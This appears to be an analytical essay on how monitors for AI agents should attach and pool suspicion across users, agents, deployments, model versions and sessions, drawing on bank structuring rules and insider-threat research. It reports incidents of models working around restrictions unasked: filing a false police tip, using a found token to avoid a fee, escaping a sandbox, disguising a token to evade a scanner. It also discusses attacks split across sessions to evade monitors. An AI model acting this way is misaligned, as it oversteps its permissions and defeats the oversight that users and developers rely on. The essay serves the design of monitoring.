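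"By or on behalf of" matters because the person who hands over the cash may not own it. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which administers the rule, gives an example in *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012). An employee deposits $5,000 into a personal account and, later the same day, $6,000 into the employer's account. If the bank knows that the same person made both deposits, it must report $11,000. The wording would suit AI agents well. Five agents that work for Dana all act on Dana's behalf, so a monitor with a similar rule would add up what they do.

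Deciding who counts as one person takes judgement. FinCEN presumes that separately incorporated businesses are independent, even if they have the same owner. A bank can conclude otherwise if, for example, they share staff and an address, or one keeps paying the other's bills. An AI provider could reasonably presume the same of organisations on its platform, and merge their records only when it has evidence that they operate as one.

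The rule also depends on what the bank knows. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Reporting Aggregation* considers a customer who gives $7,000 to each of two agents of the same money-transfer company on the same day, for the same recipient. Neither agent knows about the other payment, but the company knows about both. Like those agents, a monitor that reads one session at a time can't add up activity across sessions, however good the rule.

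Someone could still deposit $9,000 a day for five days, or $45,000 in total, without triggering a report. Congress therefore made the evasion itself a crime. Govinfo's *§ 5324. Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* bans causing or trying to cause a bank to fail to file a report in order to evade the reporting rules. FindLaw's *§ 5324. Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* gives the maximum sentence as five years in prison, or ten if the offender also breaks another federal law or the crime is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

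Structuring, the offence of splitting cash deposits to avoid bank reporting, depends on purpose, which fits the view that suspicion belongs to people. A shop that deposits $9,000 every evening because it takes that much each day has done nothing wrong. AI monitors would need to make the same distinction. Opening a new session for each job is good practice and hardly evidence of anything, but a user who opens one straight after each refusal and continues with the same request deserves more suspicion.

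Cash is much easier to add up than suspicion, though. Dollars add up exactly, and a harmless deposit doesn't hide a criminal one in the total, whereas suspicion scores are full of errors and pooling them can hide a real signal. It is also safer for banks to use a broad key, because crossing the limit only produces a report. An AI provider that added up suspicion the same way and banned whoever crossed the limit would do far more damage when it was wrong.

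### When nobody asked for the harm

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which, as far as the company can tell, nobody wanted the harm. The argument so far has assumed that somebody did. The company's Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on their browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

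Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) draws on Anthropic's account and press reports to describe an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out forms. On July 18 the model came to a page about an unsolved homicide and filled in the Philadelphia police's tip form. It claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the website contained no description. It left the name and contact fields empty and sent the form.

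The tip went to spam and never reached investigators, as the police confirmed in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on September 28, and the police called the delay unacceptable.

A user record would have been little help here. The immediate "user" was an automated test, and nothing suggests that the people who set it up wanted to mislead the police. In another case, the user was an Anthropic researcher working on a statistics project. Claude Mythos 5 avoided a state agency's data fee by running database queries with an access token that it had found in the agency's public dashboard. If this were recorded under the user, it would look as if the researcher had taken the data without paying. Anthropic attributes most of the cases to what it calls persistence, in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around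 a restriction instead of stopping. If that's right, the next user with a similar task faces the same risk, and nobody would learn of it from the researcher's record.

Unasked misbehaviour also weakens the evidence against people who really are malicious. Suppose malicious users get an agent to break through an access restriction in 2% of their tasks, on top of whatever the agent does unasked. If the agent does this unasked in only 0.1% of anyone's tasks, a break-in is 21 times as likely with a malicious user as with an innocent one (2.1% against 0.1%) and adds about 3 points to the user's record. If the agent does it unasked in 2% of tasks, a break-in is only twice as likely (4% against 2%) and adds about 0.7. Allowing for the small subtraction for each clean task, the monitor would need about 230 tasks on average to reach the threshold of 10 in the first case and about 1,260 in the second,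 even though the malicious users behave identically in both. A monitor that scored every break-in at 3 points regardless would accuse many innocent people once their company switched to a model that breaks through restrictions unasked more often.

Nobody outside Anthropic can put real figures into that calculation. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company didn't disclose how many incidents it found, how many transcripts it reviewed or in what share of runs the behaviour appeared. The cases do show that the unasked rate isn't zero, including in ordinary work such as the statistics project.

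OpenAI has started to label some of this evidence separately. Its documentation lists safety alerts to developers for potentially unintended data access and potentially unintended destructive activity. Each alert identifies the request and the model, and records whether OpenAI registered a block on the request, though a registered block doesn't confirm that the model's response stopped. A monitor could use labels like these to keep an agent's mistakes from counting as evidence of a user's intent, provided that it can tell mistakes from deliberate misuse. Otherwise, it could record a malicious user's theft as an accident.

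Someone other than the account's owner can also cause harm. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reports that some attempted misuse involved stolen credentials from business customers. A record on the customer would then attach suspicion to the victim. The record is still worth keeping, because Anthropic says such thefts are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour, and a monitor needs a history of the customer's normal behaviour to compare against. But the monitor should be slow to conclude that the customer has become malicious.

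### Whether the operator is answerable anyway

Defenders of the user record can reply that there are reasons to keep one besides judging intent. Whoever deploys an agent chooses its instructions, its tools and the systems it can reach. The people who ran the Philadelphia test could have prohibited form submissions or used copies of webpages instead of live ones. Nobody else involved could have done so, including the police, who argued in Fortune that technology companies must take all appropriate steps to keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. Anthropic also responded largely as an operator. It switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations, pending better monitoring, and built tools that blocked all the described cases in its tests.

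Some of OpenAI's rules already put duties on operators. OpenAI tells operators whose agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to check each proposed action against the approved scope before it happens, refuse unauthorised ones, send ambiguous or high-risk changes to a human and keep logs. The agent should also stop if the reviewing system is unavailable. An operator who ignores all this and lets an agent act on other people's servers has been negligent, even if nobody intended a break-in.

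This reply is convincing about who should fix the problem, and it justifies telling the operator, demanding changes and restricting the deployment if none follow. It doesn't justify treating the operator as a likely criminal. An operator's failure to limit an agent's tools, or to act on a warning, is strong evidence of negligence, but the agent's break-in may be very weak evidence that the operator is malicious. If a monitor combines both kinds of evidence into one score, a careless business with a badly configured agent can score the same as a criminal group, and the reviewer has to work out again which of the two it is.

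The Philadelphia case is also easier than most, because Anthropic trained the model, wrote the instructions and ran the test. Usually different companies do these things. A small firm that rents an agent can restrict the agent's tools, but it can't retrain the model, and it may not know that the model has done the same thing for other customers. The model's developer is better placed to find out, if it keeps records across customers.

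## Attaching suspicion to the agent

Some faults belong to the agent regardless of who is using it. In the invented company's log, the shared coding agent looked for passwords without being asked, once while working for Dana and once while working for Omar. Each user's record gets two points for this. But if the agent has a habit of collecting passwords, both users are innocent. Each user's record contains only one of the events, while the agent's record contains both. The agent's record will also still be useful next week, when a third employee with no record starts using the same agent.

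Such a habit could come from several parts of the agent. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026), a paper on what gives an AI agent a continuing self, explains that an agent's information can be stored in the model's weights, the current context or external memory. Training may have left the model with a tendency to get past obstacles. The agent's standing instructions, which go into the context of every session, may tell it to finish jobs without asking. A note in its memory may list a password as the quickest way into the database. All of these persist into the next task, so if misconduct does repeat across tasks, the pattern should appear in the agent's record.

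Arbel and colleagues argue that the law will sometimes have to look beyond the user and act on the AI itself. They distinguish "thin" identification, which connects an AI's action to a responsible human, from "thick" identification, which sorts AIs into lasting units with coherent goals of their own. As an analogy, they imagine a legal system that could punish only Wal-Mart when one of its employees went on a killing spree. The company might not have been able to know the employee's plans, while the employee could have chosen not to kill anyone.

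A monitor doesn't have to deter an agent or decide whether it has goals, because removing the agent's access to a database works either way. But the monitor still has to restrict whatever contains the fault.

### Comparing an agent with its own past

Corporate security teams have long kept records on machines as well as people. In insider-threat monitoring, they look for employees, or intruders using employees' access, who are stealing data from inside the network. A stable record gives them something to compare new behaviour with. In a test with a simulated attack, the product that Munson and colleagues describe flagged a computer that had collected 3.2 gigabytes from another machine, when the product had predicted about 10 megabytes. It based that prediction partly on how much data the computer had sent and which part of the network the computer belonged to.

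The same product counts how many different internal machines each computer has contacted in the past month. Multi-day totals help most with this kind of count. Suppose an agent contacts the same 20 machines every day, and an intruder who has hijacked it adds five new ones a day in search of valuable data. A monitor that resets each morning would count 25 machines a day instead of 20, which could easily be a busy day. A 28-day count would reach 160 instead of 20, because it includes the agent's usual machines only once and adds every new machine the intruder contacts.

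Keeping one record per machine also lets the product combine different kinds of evidence. It ranks every machine on how much it explores the network, collects data and sends data out, then multiplies the three ranks and takes the cube root. A backup server that ranks 1st for collecting data but 400th for the other two would score about 54. A computer that ranks 10th for all three would score 10, which is more suspicious. This method would suit AI agents well, since most of their individual actions have an innocent explanation.

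AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* applies personal baselines to AI agents. It recommends collecting two to four weeks of data on each agent, including which tools it chooses and how often it escalates problems, then looking for departures from that baseline. The baseline should be updated weekly for agents in active development and monthly or less often for stable ones. Otherwise, as an agent's work changed, the monitor would eventually flag every day as abnormal.

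A moving baseline can also come to treat misconduct as normal if it grows slowly. If an agent copies 5% more data each week, its behaviour changes little from week to week, but after half a year it copies about three and a half times as much. Munson and colleagues reduce this risk by using a machine's own history only if its activity has been regular. They also train one shared model on the whole network, so that a machine with an intruder already on it can't set its own standard of normal behaviour.

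Comparison with peers is less reliable for AI agents, because a company's agents may all run on the same language model. If that model tends to bypass access restrictions, all the agents will do it and none will stand out. Comparing an agent with its own past won't reveal a tendency it has always had either. Baselines are good at detecting changes, such as a hijacking, a poisoned memory or a bad update. To detect a lasting tendency, a monitor needs a standard that doesn't come from the agents' behaviour, such as a rule that agents may not use passwords nobody gave them.

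### Identifiers and incident histories

A monitor can keep a record on an agent only if it recognises the agent each time. This takes work even with ordinary computers. A laptop has one network address at home and another at the office, and two cloud machines can have the same address at different times, so Munson and colleagues' product first translates addresses into stable machine names. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that addresses may not reliably identify an AI agent instance either, and proposes giving each instance a unique ID. The paper compares this to the process IDs that let an operating system monitor a running program and limit its resources.

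*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes such a scheme in more detail. It bases the scheme on aircraft tail numbers, which link a particular plane to its incident and maintenance history. An AI's ID would identify one instance, which the paper treats as roughly one user's chat session, and would contain or link to information about that instance. The incident history could cover incidents involving that instance, the same user, one version of the system, or all versions.

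In one of their scenarios, an agent that gathers recommendations for its user from many websites malfunctions and begins to spam discussion forums. Each website can block the agent, but the agent can still move on to others. If the agent presents the same ID everywhere, the websites can report it to the company that runs it, which then receives several complaints about one agent and can shut it down. In another scenario, a user's agent creates sub-agents to make scam phone calls. Each sub-agent's ID is linked to the original agent's, so investigators can trace a single call back to the user.

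Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments. They argue that an ID shouldn't be the only evidence in an investigation, because if IDs are easy to forge, an attacker can present someone else's and direct suspicion at an innocent user. No company issues IDs to agents that people run on their own computers. A user could also copy an old conversation into a new session by hand, and the new session's ID wouldn't be linked to the old session's.

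For a basic version, they suggest linking each ID to incidents involving the whole system, then adding histories for individual instances if future instances last longer. Linking to system-wide incidents makes sense for chat sessions, which may end before anyone has reported a problem. The case for an individual history is much stronger for an agent that works for months with the same memory.

### Risk scores in current products

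Microsoft's identity service, Entra, keeps risk records on agents and can give each agent an identity with a named human sponsor. Microsoft advises against running agents through ordinary user accounts, partly because it tuned its risk detection for human sign-ins. Mixing agents' activity into those accounts makes detection worse for both humans and agents.

Microsoft establishes what is normal for each agent, then looks for use of unfamiliar resources, a jump in sign-ins, or failed attempts to reach something the agent isn't authorised to use. Each detection contributes to the agent's risk level, and customers can block agents whose risk is low, medium or high. All the detections currently run offline, so they may flag an agent only after it has used the resource. Administrators can see the detections for up to 90 days.

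There are two ways to clear an agent. "Confirm safe" marks a false positive and tells the system to avoid flagging similar activity. "Dismiss risk" clears the agent but lets the system keep flagging similar activity, which is appropriate when the alert was accurate but the activity turned out to be harmless. The distinction is useful because clearing an agent shouldn't always mean changing the detector.

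Microsoft's descriptions mostly treat these signs as possible evidence that an attacker has taken over the agent. But an agent that works around restrictions without being asked might also fail to open some resources and succeed with unfamiliar ones. The risk level alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. They need different remedies, because replacing stolen credentials stops an attacker but doesn't change a model's tendency to work around restrictions.

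Microsoft also rates the impact of blocking risky agents as low, reasoning that a block affects only agents that behave anomalously, not legitimate ones. That is too optimistic, because legitimate agents can behave anomalously too. An agent that prepares a company's accounts once a quarter may open files it hasn't touched for three months, and a monitor could reasonably flag this.

A separate Microsoft product for managing insider risk treats agents much like employees. According to Microsoft's *Configure agent-specific risk detection controls*, administrators add agents to a policy the same way they add users. The product starts scoring an agent's activity after a trigger event, such as sending data out of the company. In an online discussion, Microsoft (2026) said that the product compares signals from the agent with the policy's indicators and with behavioural baselines, then combines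 them into a risk score.

### When a record carries over from session to session

One developer tested how false positives change when suspicion follows an agent between sessions. The developer has a business in this field and used their own monitoring system, which kept a ledger that carried risk forward under a fixed identity. The ledger multiplied false positives on harmless activity by 2.16 to 5.42, compared with judging each session without it.

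The underlying detector was poor. Even without accumulation, it fired on about 20% of harmless traffic, and the developer blames it for the problem. At that rate, even the smaller multiple would mean flagging about 43% of harmless traffic. (The larger multiple must come from a setting with a lower starting rate, since five times 20% is 100%.) The result comes from a single system, but it counts against the developer's own product, so a commercial bias in the product's favour is unlikely.

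The ledger's design probably made things worse too. Old risk faded with time, but the ledger never subtracted risk for clean sessions. Suppose a detector fires on 20% of harmless sessions and 40% of harmful ones. With log-likelihood scores, an alert adds about 0.69 and a session without one subtracts about 0.29, so a harmless agent's record falls by 0.09 per session on average. If the monitor leaves out the subtractions, the same agent's record rises by 0.14 per session on average before decay. The test is therefore a good reason not to add up a weak detector's alerts, but it doesn't show that the agent is the wrong thing to attach suspicion to.

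A company can also limit the damage by not relying on one total. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests treating an agent's reputation as a portfolio of credentials for specific contexts. It separates reputation, the agent's public history, from trust, the threshold someone sets before delegating a particular task. Suspicion could work the same way, so an agent with a few points on its record might still be allowed to summarise reports but not to move money.

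### When it is still the same agent

*Agent Identity Evals* (2025) defines an agent's identity as the set of attributes that stay the same, or close enough, over a chosen period. Whether an agent counts as the same agent therefore depends on which attributes and which period someone chooses. An agent may keep its name and purpose for a year while its model changes four times. The attributes that matter for a monitor are the ones that could have caused the suspicious behaviour.

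Researchers disagree about how to treat an agent after its model changes. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, define a lasting agent by its identity, memory and code, and treat the model as a replaceable part. They moved an established agent from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude and kept its identity, memory and task history. Chan and colleagues would give the system a new identifier after such a change. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026), a paper on how agents can trust each other's claims, would go further by making earlier evidence expire until the agent passes new checks.

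Zhao and Zhao want the agent's work to continue, but say their results don't establish that the agent behaves the same afterwards. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* addresses agents that get worse overnight but keep a good reputation. Letting old trust expire makes sense in that case, but letting old suspicion expire could clear an agent that is still unsafe. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* notes that replacing an agent's model leaves most of its stored memories, beliefs and goals in place, though the new model may use them differently. A poisoned memory could therefore go on doing harm.

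A better rule would reduce suspicion according to the probability that the change removed the fault. Suppose a monitor considers an agent 80% likely to be faulty, with the fault equally likely to be in the weights or in the memory. If the new model doesn't have the fault, the agent is still 40% likely to be faulty. That may justify testing it again before restoring its full access.

Changes to the prompt should be handled the same way. Zhao and Zhao count prompts as part of the agent's code, so editing a prompt creates a new revision of the same agent. Much of the old evidence no longer applies if the operator deleted the instruction that caused the misconduct, but all of it still applies if the operator only corrected a spelling mistake. If a monitor opened a new record after every edit, operators could clear an agent's history by making a trivial change.

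Wiping an agent's memory removes a poisoned note but doesn't change the weights or instructions. Chan and colleagues suggest that a saved and reloaded session should keep its ID, since its earlier incidents may help explain what it does next. A new chat gets a new ID. A monitor can disregard past suspicious behavior that clearly came from the deleted memory, but a wipe is a weak reason to disregard behavior whose cause is unknown.

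Suspicion is harder to attach to an agent that has been copied. If somebody copies an agent's files to a second server, both copies have the same identifier, and Zhao and Zhao point out that both could then act as the original. Their system authorizes only one cooperating copy to continue, but it can't control a malicious copy with its own working credentials. Microsoft lets all the replicas of an agent share one identity. Chan and colleagues would give two branches of a conversation separate IDs, each linked to their common ancestor.

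Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, each doing ten tasks a day, and the monitor raises a false alert on 1% of tasks. A record shared by all the copies would get about 100 false alerts a day, typically varying by about ten. If one copy reads a poisoned document and sets off alerts on five of its ten tasks, those five are hard to notice in the shared record. A separate record for that copy would normally get one alert every ten days, so five in one day would stand out.

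Now suppose a bad update raises every copy's alert rate from 1% to 1.5%. A single copy goes from one alert every ten days to about one every seven, which nobody would notice for a long time. The shared record goes from 100 alerts a day to 150, an increase of five times the usual variation. This calculation assumes that the false alerts are independent, but it shows why neither record can replace the other.

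### What a flag passes on

A third level, the *configured deployment*, lies between the single instance and the model. It is the combination of model, instructions and tools that a business has set up and may run in many copies. A flag at each level affects different agents and should lapse for different reasons.

| Record attached to | Fault it fits best | What inherits the flag | When the flag should lapse |
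|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | Poisoned memory or a hijacked session | The same instance after a reload, and any branches or sub-agents it created | When the operator removes the affected memory or ends the hijacking, and checks the sub-agents |
| Configured deployment | Bad instructions or unnecessary permissions | Every copy with that configuration, including new ones | When the operator corrects the configuration |
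| Model version | A disposition from training | Every customer's agents that use that version | When a new version passes tests for the same fault |

Microsoft's close equivalent of the deployment level is the blueprint, a template for creating agent identities. A policy on a blueprint covers all the agents made from it, including later ones, and disabling the blueprint prevents them all from signing in. Microsoft's rules for blocking individual agents don't apply when a blueprint obtains permission to create new identities. An administrator who suspects the configuration should therefore act on the blueprint, which may otherwise produce another agent with the same fault.

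A flag on a model version affects far more people. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise, harmful actions were concentrated in one model, which was a good reason to investigate that model but not to cut off everyone who used it. A flag on a model version is better used to trigger tests, closer monitoring and a correction by the developer. The same applies to models that customers have trained further. Chan and colleagues would give these models a new system identifier with a link to the original, which a monitor could use to decide which faults to test for without assuming that they are still there.

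Products don't always separate agents' identities in a way that suits monitoring. In Foundry, Microsoft's service for building agents, all the unpublished agents in a project share one identity. If one of them misbehaves during development, a record on that identity casts suspicion on all the others. Publishing an agent gives it a new identity, and the company using it has to assign its permissions again. Microsoft's page about this change doesn't mention risk history. If the history starts afresh, an agent that misbehaved in testing gets a clean record just as it starts real work. If the history carries over, the agent also inherits suspicion from every other agent in the project. Giving an agent its own identity before serious testing avoids both problems, and Microsoft recommends publishing agents that are ready for integration testing.

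Identities can also be too short-lived. Microsoft supports agent identities that a company creates for one task and deletes afterward. Each agent's record then covers only that task, and the monitor can connect it to the next agent's record only through the blueprint or the user.

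## Attaching suspicion to the task or session

A company could open a clean suspicion record for every task or session, giving longer-lived agents the same fresh start as agents created for a single task.

In the invented log, Omar's backup job had seven points, more than any other task. But the job was to move the backups to a new server, and a monitor with that information can explain some of the points. A backup is a copy of the data, so the agent had to copy the customer table somewhere, and the unlisted machine may well be the new server. Those two events account for three of the seven points. The other four, for using a password it had found and switching off logging, are harder to explain. Copying the customer table would also have been hard to explain if the agent had done it while fixing Dana's login page.

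The same action can add much more suspicion in one task than in another. Suppose agents copy a customer table in 90% of harmless backup jobs and 95% of backup jobs that involve misbehaviour. Copying it during a backup then adds only 0.05 points to a log-likelihood record. If they copy the table in 1% of harmless bug fixes and 20% of bug fixes that involve misbehaviour, copying it during a bug fix adds 3 points.

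This is a good reason to score each event in the context of its task, but the monitor could still add the 3 points to Dana's user record. The reasons for closing the record when the task ends are more practical. If the monitor misreads Monday's bug fix, Dana loses some time on Monday but starts Tuesday's sales report with no points. In the developer's test described earlier, a ledger that carried risk between sessions at least doubled the false positives.

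Narrow records are also easier to investigate. Garchery and Granitzer (2020), in *ADSAGE*, criticise systems that give each employee one score for a whole day, because an analyst still has to work out which actions caused an alert. Their detector scores every log entry separately, so an alert points to a particular logon or email. They add that the analyst will then need to review at least the employee's whole day for context. A session is a reasonable compromise, since it is often short enough to read and contains much of the context.

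Finally, a monitor that judges each session alone can delete most of what it has read when the session ends. But records on people tend to grow, because more background may improve the predictions. CERT, a widely used set of simulated employee logs, even includes each employee's Big Five personality scores, according to *Deep Learning for Insider Threat Detection* (2020).

### Judging a session as a whole

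A monitor that checks single actions only has to compare each one with a list of what the agent may do. Judging a session requires the task, the user's restrictions and all the actions so far, and the monitor has to work out what those actions are leading to. It has to repeat this as the session continues, because later actions can change the meaning of earlier ones. Reading the whole customer table to prepare a sales report is only wasteful, but it looks much more suspicious once the agent starts sending data to an outside service.

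OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why the company began monitoring whole sessions. During limited internal use, a model designed to work alone for very long periods often kept looking for ways around its restrictions, where earlier models had stopped and returned to the user. In one test, the model was told to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service. It instead followed the project's public instructions, which were to post results on GitHub, a website for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to block outside access, and then posted the results on GitHub.

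In another case, a scanner blocked the model after detecting an access token, which works like a password. The model disguised the token and told the user that it was doing so to get past the scanner. OpenAI concludes that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when nobody would have approved the outcome.

The company paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole session for signs that the model is bypassing a user's restriction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can inspect it and let the work continue if the alarm was false. A false alarm therefore only interrupts the work, and the user usually knows what the task required. This approach suits an agent that misbehaves without being asked to, but it would do little about a user who wanted the harm, because that user could tell the agent to continue.

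OpenAI tested the safeguards by recreating a few situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model explored its user's other machines and tried unsuccessfully to get into colleagues' machines, without a good reason. The before-and-after comparison is inexact because the model didn't necessarily repeat its earlier misconduct in each replay. OpenAI doesn't give detection or false-alarm rates, though it describes the first version as deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt less often.

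A session is also not always a fine-grained key. OpenAI expects such models to work for hours, days or even weeks, and a three-week session could contain more activity than many users' entire records. Harmless work can then dilute the evidence within the session. OpenAI found that its models were worse at retaining instructions during long runs until it trained them to do better. A monitor that is itself a language model could well have the same problem and lose track of a restriction the user set two weeks earlier.

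### Sessions, days and weeks in simulated companies

Insider-threat researchers have compared records of different lengths, mostly using the CERT data from Carnegie Mellon University. According to *Insight-LLM* (2025), version 5.2 of the dataset simulates 2,000 employees from January 2010 to June 2011 and contains nearly 80 million activities, including 10,306 abnormal ones that experts added for 99 of the employees. A session in these studies generally runs from logon to logoff, so it may include several tasks by the same person.

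Malicious sessions are rare even among the malicious employees. Version 6.2 has five malicious insiders. One had 53 malicious sessions out of 627, while the other four had at most nine each, including one with a single malicious session out of 679. By the rough square-root rule given earlier, the insider with 53 is the only one for whom adding up a person's whole history would work better than watching individual sessions.

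Le and Zincir-Heywood (2019), in *Machine learning based Insider Threat Modelling and Detection*, compared session, day and week records in version 5.2. They trained three standard kinds of classifier on up to 400 employees' data from the first half of the period, then tested them on the second half. They counted an employee as flagged if a classifier flagged any of that employee's records. Each cell below shows the share of malicious insiders flagged, followed by the share of innocent employees flagged.

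| Classifier | Session records | Day records | Week records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90.5% / 7.1% | 92.6% / 8.4% | 93.2% / 8.4% |
| Random forest | 82.2% / 0.5% | 79.7% / 0.3% | 69.5% / 0.01% |
| Neural network | 86.8% / 2.9% | 91.4% / 3.4% | 78.2% / 2.5% |

Le and Zincir-Heywood judged session records the best candidate because they combined high detection with fast response. The advantage in speed is clearer than the one in detection. One kind of insider in the data misuses other people's accounts and emails files out, typically for more than two months. The random forest caught all of these insiders in their first malicious session when it used session records, but with week records it caught 95% of them and took more than a week longer on average.

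Week records can also hide a brief attack by averaging it with the rest of the week's activity. For IT sabotage, which lasts about a day and a half in the data, the neural network's detection rate was 91% with session records and only 3% with week records. The test included only seven such insiders, but the random forest's rate also fell, from 100% to 34%. For data theft by departing employees, which lasts about eight weeks, the neural network did best with day records, at 68%, compared with 59% for week records and 50% for session records.

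Most of these insiders had several malicious sessions, so the classifiers had several chances to catch them. With session records, the random forest recognised only 30% of malicious sessions but caught 82% of the insiders, because one recognised session was enough. The method therefore already pools evidence by person. An operator who let each alert expire with its session would not get the same benefit.

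The results also weaken the argument that a false alarm ends with the session. Logistic regression wrongly flagged 0.26% of harmless sessions. An average employee had about 260 sessions in the test period, so if these errors had been spread at random, about half of the innocent employees would have had at least one. Only 7% did, so the errors were concentrated on a fairly small group, perhaps because their jobs were unusual. A monitor that starts afresh each session would keep flagging these employees, because it would have no record that earlier alarms were false. Keeping a record of cleared alarms for longer than the suspicion itself would help.

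A follow-up study, *Analyzing Data Granularity Levels for Insider Threat Detection Using Machine Learning* (2020), reports detecting up to 85% of malicious insiders with a false positive rate of 0.78%, in some cases within 14 minutes of the first malicious action. About 5% of the employees in version 5.2 are malicious, a larger share than in most real companies. If only one employee in 1,000 were malicious, a detector with the same rates would flag about nine innocent people for every guilty one.

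Session records worked less well than week records when classifiers were moved to an unfamiliar company. Le and Zincir-Heywood trained classifiers on version 5.2 and tested them on version 6.2, which simulates a company with a different structure. Logistic regression flagged 86% of innocent employees when it used session records and 28% when it used week records. A provider that trains a session monitor on one customer's agents should probably expect similar trouble when it moves the monitor to another customer.

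*Image-based Insider Threat Detection via Geometric Transformation* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2021) found that day records worked best. The researchers trained a separate model of normal behaviour for each employee in version 4.2 of the data. A malicious record scored as more suspicious than a harmless one 88% of the time for days, 86% for weeks and 82% for sessions, where guessing would give 50%. Finer records preserve more detail, but a smaller share of them are malicious. The data had one malicious week for every 212 harmless ones, but one malicious session for every 421 harmless ones. Sessions also vary greatly in length and activity, which makes it harder to define a normal one.

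Li and colleagues note that Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that performance got steadily worse as records became finer. They think their result differs because they used a separate model for each employee, with few weeks of data to learn from, whereas Chattopadhyay and colleagues used one model for everyone. They recommend finding suspicious days first, then looking more closely at the activity within them.

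The best window length seems to depend on how long the misconduct lasts. *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (Beadles and Cain, 2026) divided version 5.2 into windows of 12 to 96 hours. For campaigns that typically last about two months, the chance that an attack window scored above a harmless one rose from 72% with 12-hour windows to 90% with 96-hour windows. For attacks that typically last one to six days, it peaked at 84% with 24-hour windows. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Beadles and Cain chose the weights in their scoring formula using the test data.

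Beadles and Cain also tried scoring each day as its own window and combining only the highest scores in each six-day stretch. A stretch containing an attack had a 94% chance of scoring above a harmless one when they used the top two days, compared with 91% for the top three. They attribute this to most of the evidence falling in a few windows, so that including more of them mainly adds noise. They don't report a result for the single highest day, so it isn't clear from their results how much combining two days helped. Their results by type of attack also cover only the shorter attacks, and it isn't clear that two days would be enough for a two-month campaign.

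The most fine-grained records are single events. Garchery and Granitzer's event-level detector found most of the threats that appeared in the logon records it read. But when they counted all threats, a system by Tuor and colleagues that scored whole days did much better. Averaged over investigation budgets of up to 400 employees a day in a company of 4,000, the day-level system found 73% of threats, while the event-level detector found 43% when reading logons and 45% when reading emails. Garchery and Granitzer call the comparison unfair because the day-level system read all the logs and theirs read only one kind at a time. The gap may therefore be due more to how many kinds of logs each system read than to how much time each record covered.

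An AI agent can do in an hour what takes an employee several days, so the best record length for people is a poor guide for agents. But the best length for agents, as for people, probably depends on how long the misconduct lasts.

### When an attack crosses sessions

A patient attacker can always spread the misconduct over a longer period than the record covers. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) introduced a benchmark for this problem called CSTM-Bench. It has two sets of 54 scenarios. In each set, 26 scenarios contain an attack spread over several sessions, 14 contain only ordinary work, and 14 contain harmless work that resembles an attack, such as a long series of routine approvals followed by one more request. In every scenario, the agent has a particular job and written rules. For example, a customer support agent must not reveal internal systems.

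An attack scenario in the original set has an average of about four attack messages, scattered among roughly 24 sessions. To make the disguised set, Azarafrooz had a language model rewrite the suspicious sessions to read like authorised work while keeping concrete details such as file names and web addresses. The harmless scenarios stayed the same.

Three monitors, all using the same Claude model, then tried to find the attacks. The per-session judge read each session alone and flagged the scenario if any one session broke the agent's rules. The full-log reader read all the sessions together in chronological order. The third monitor read only a memory of up to 50 items, which a separate program filled with the messages that stood out most.

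| Monitor | Attacks caught, original set | Attacks caught, disguised set | False alarms, ordinary work | False alarms, look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-session judge | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Full-log reader | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| 50-item memory | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

On the original set, judging each session alone caught every attack. Splitting an attack across sessions does not hide it if one of the pieces still looks bad. On the disguised set, the per-session judge missed 12 attacks, because none of their sessions broke the rules when read alone.

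Reading the full log was no better, as the full-log reader caught only five of those 12 attacks and missed six others that the per-session judge caught. In each of those six, at least one session openly broke the rules, but most of the log looked like authorised work and the reader treated the bad session as a minor anomaly. Even the longest log took up less than 15% of what the model could read at once, so lack of space did not cause the misses. The memory did better, catching 19 attacks, apparently because it removed much of the harmless material before the model made its decision. It missed one attack that the full-log reader caught, after the rewriting made the important messages look too ordinary to keep.

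The false alarms count against the idea that narrow records protect innocent users. The per-session judge raised the most, including alarms on nine of the 14 look-alikes, partly because it had many chances to be wrong. The harmless scenarios average about 17 sessions each, so a judge that wrongly flagged 6% of look-alike sessions at random would raise an alarm on roughly nine of the 14. But a session can also look suspicious only because the monitor has no access to the earlier work that explains it. In the invented company, an agent that resumes Omar's backup job in a new session might connect to an unlisted machine as its first action. Without the previous session, the monitor couldn't tell that the machine was the new server.

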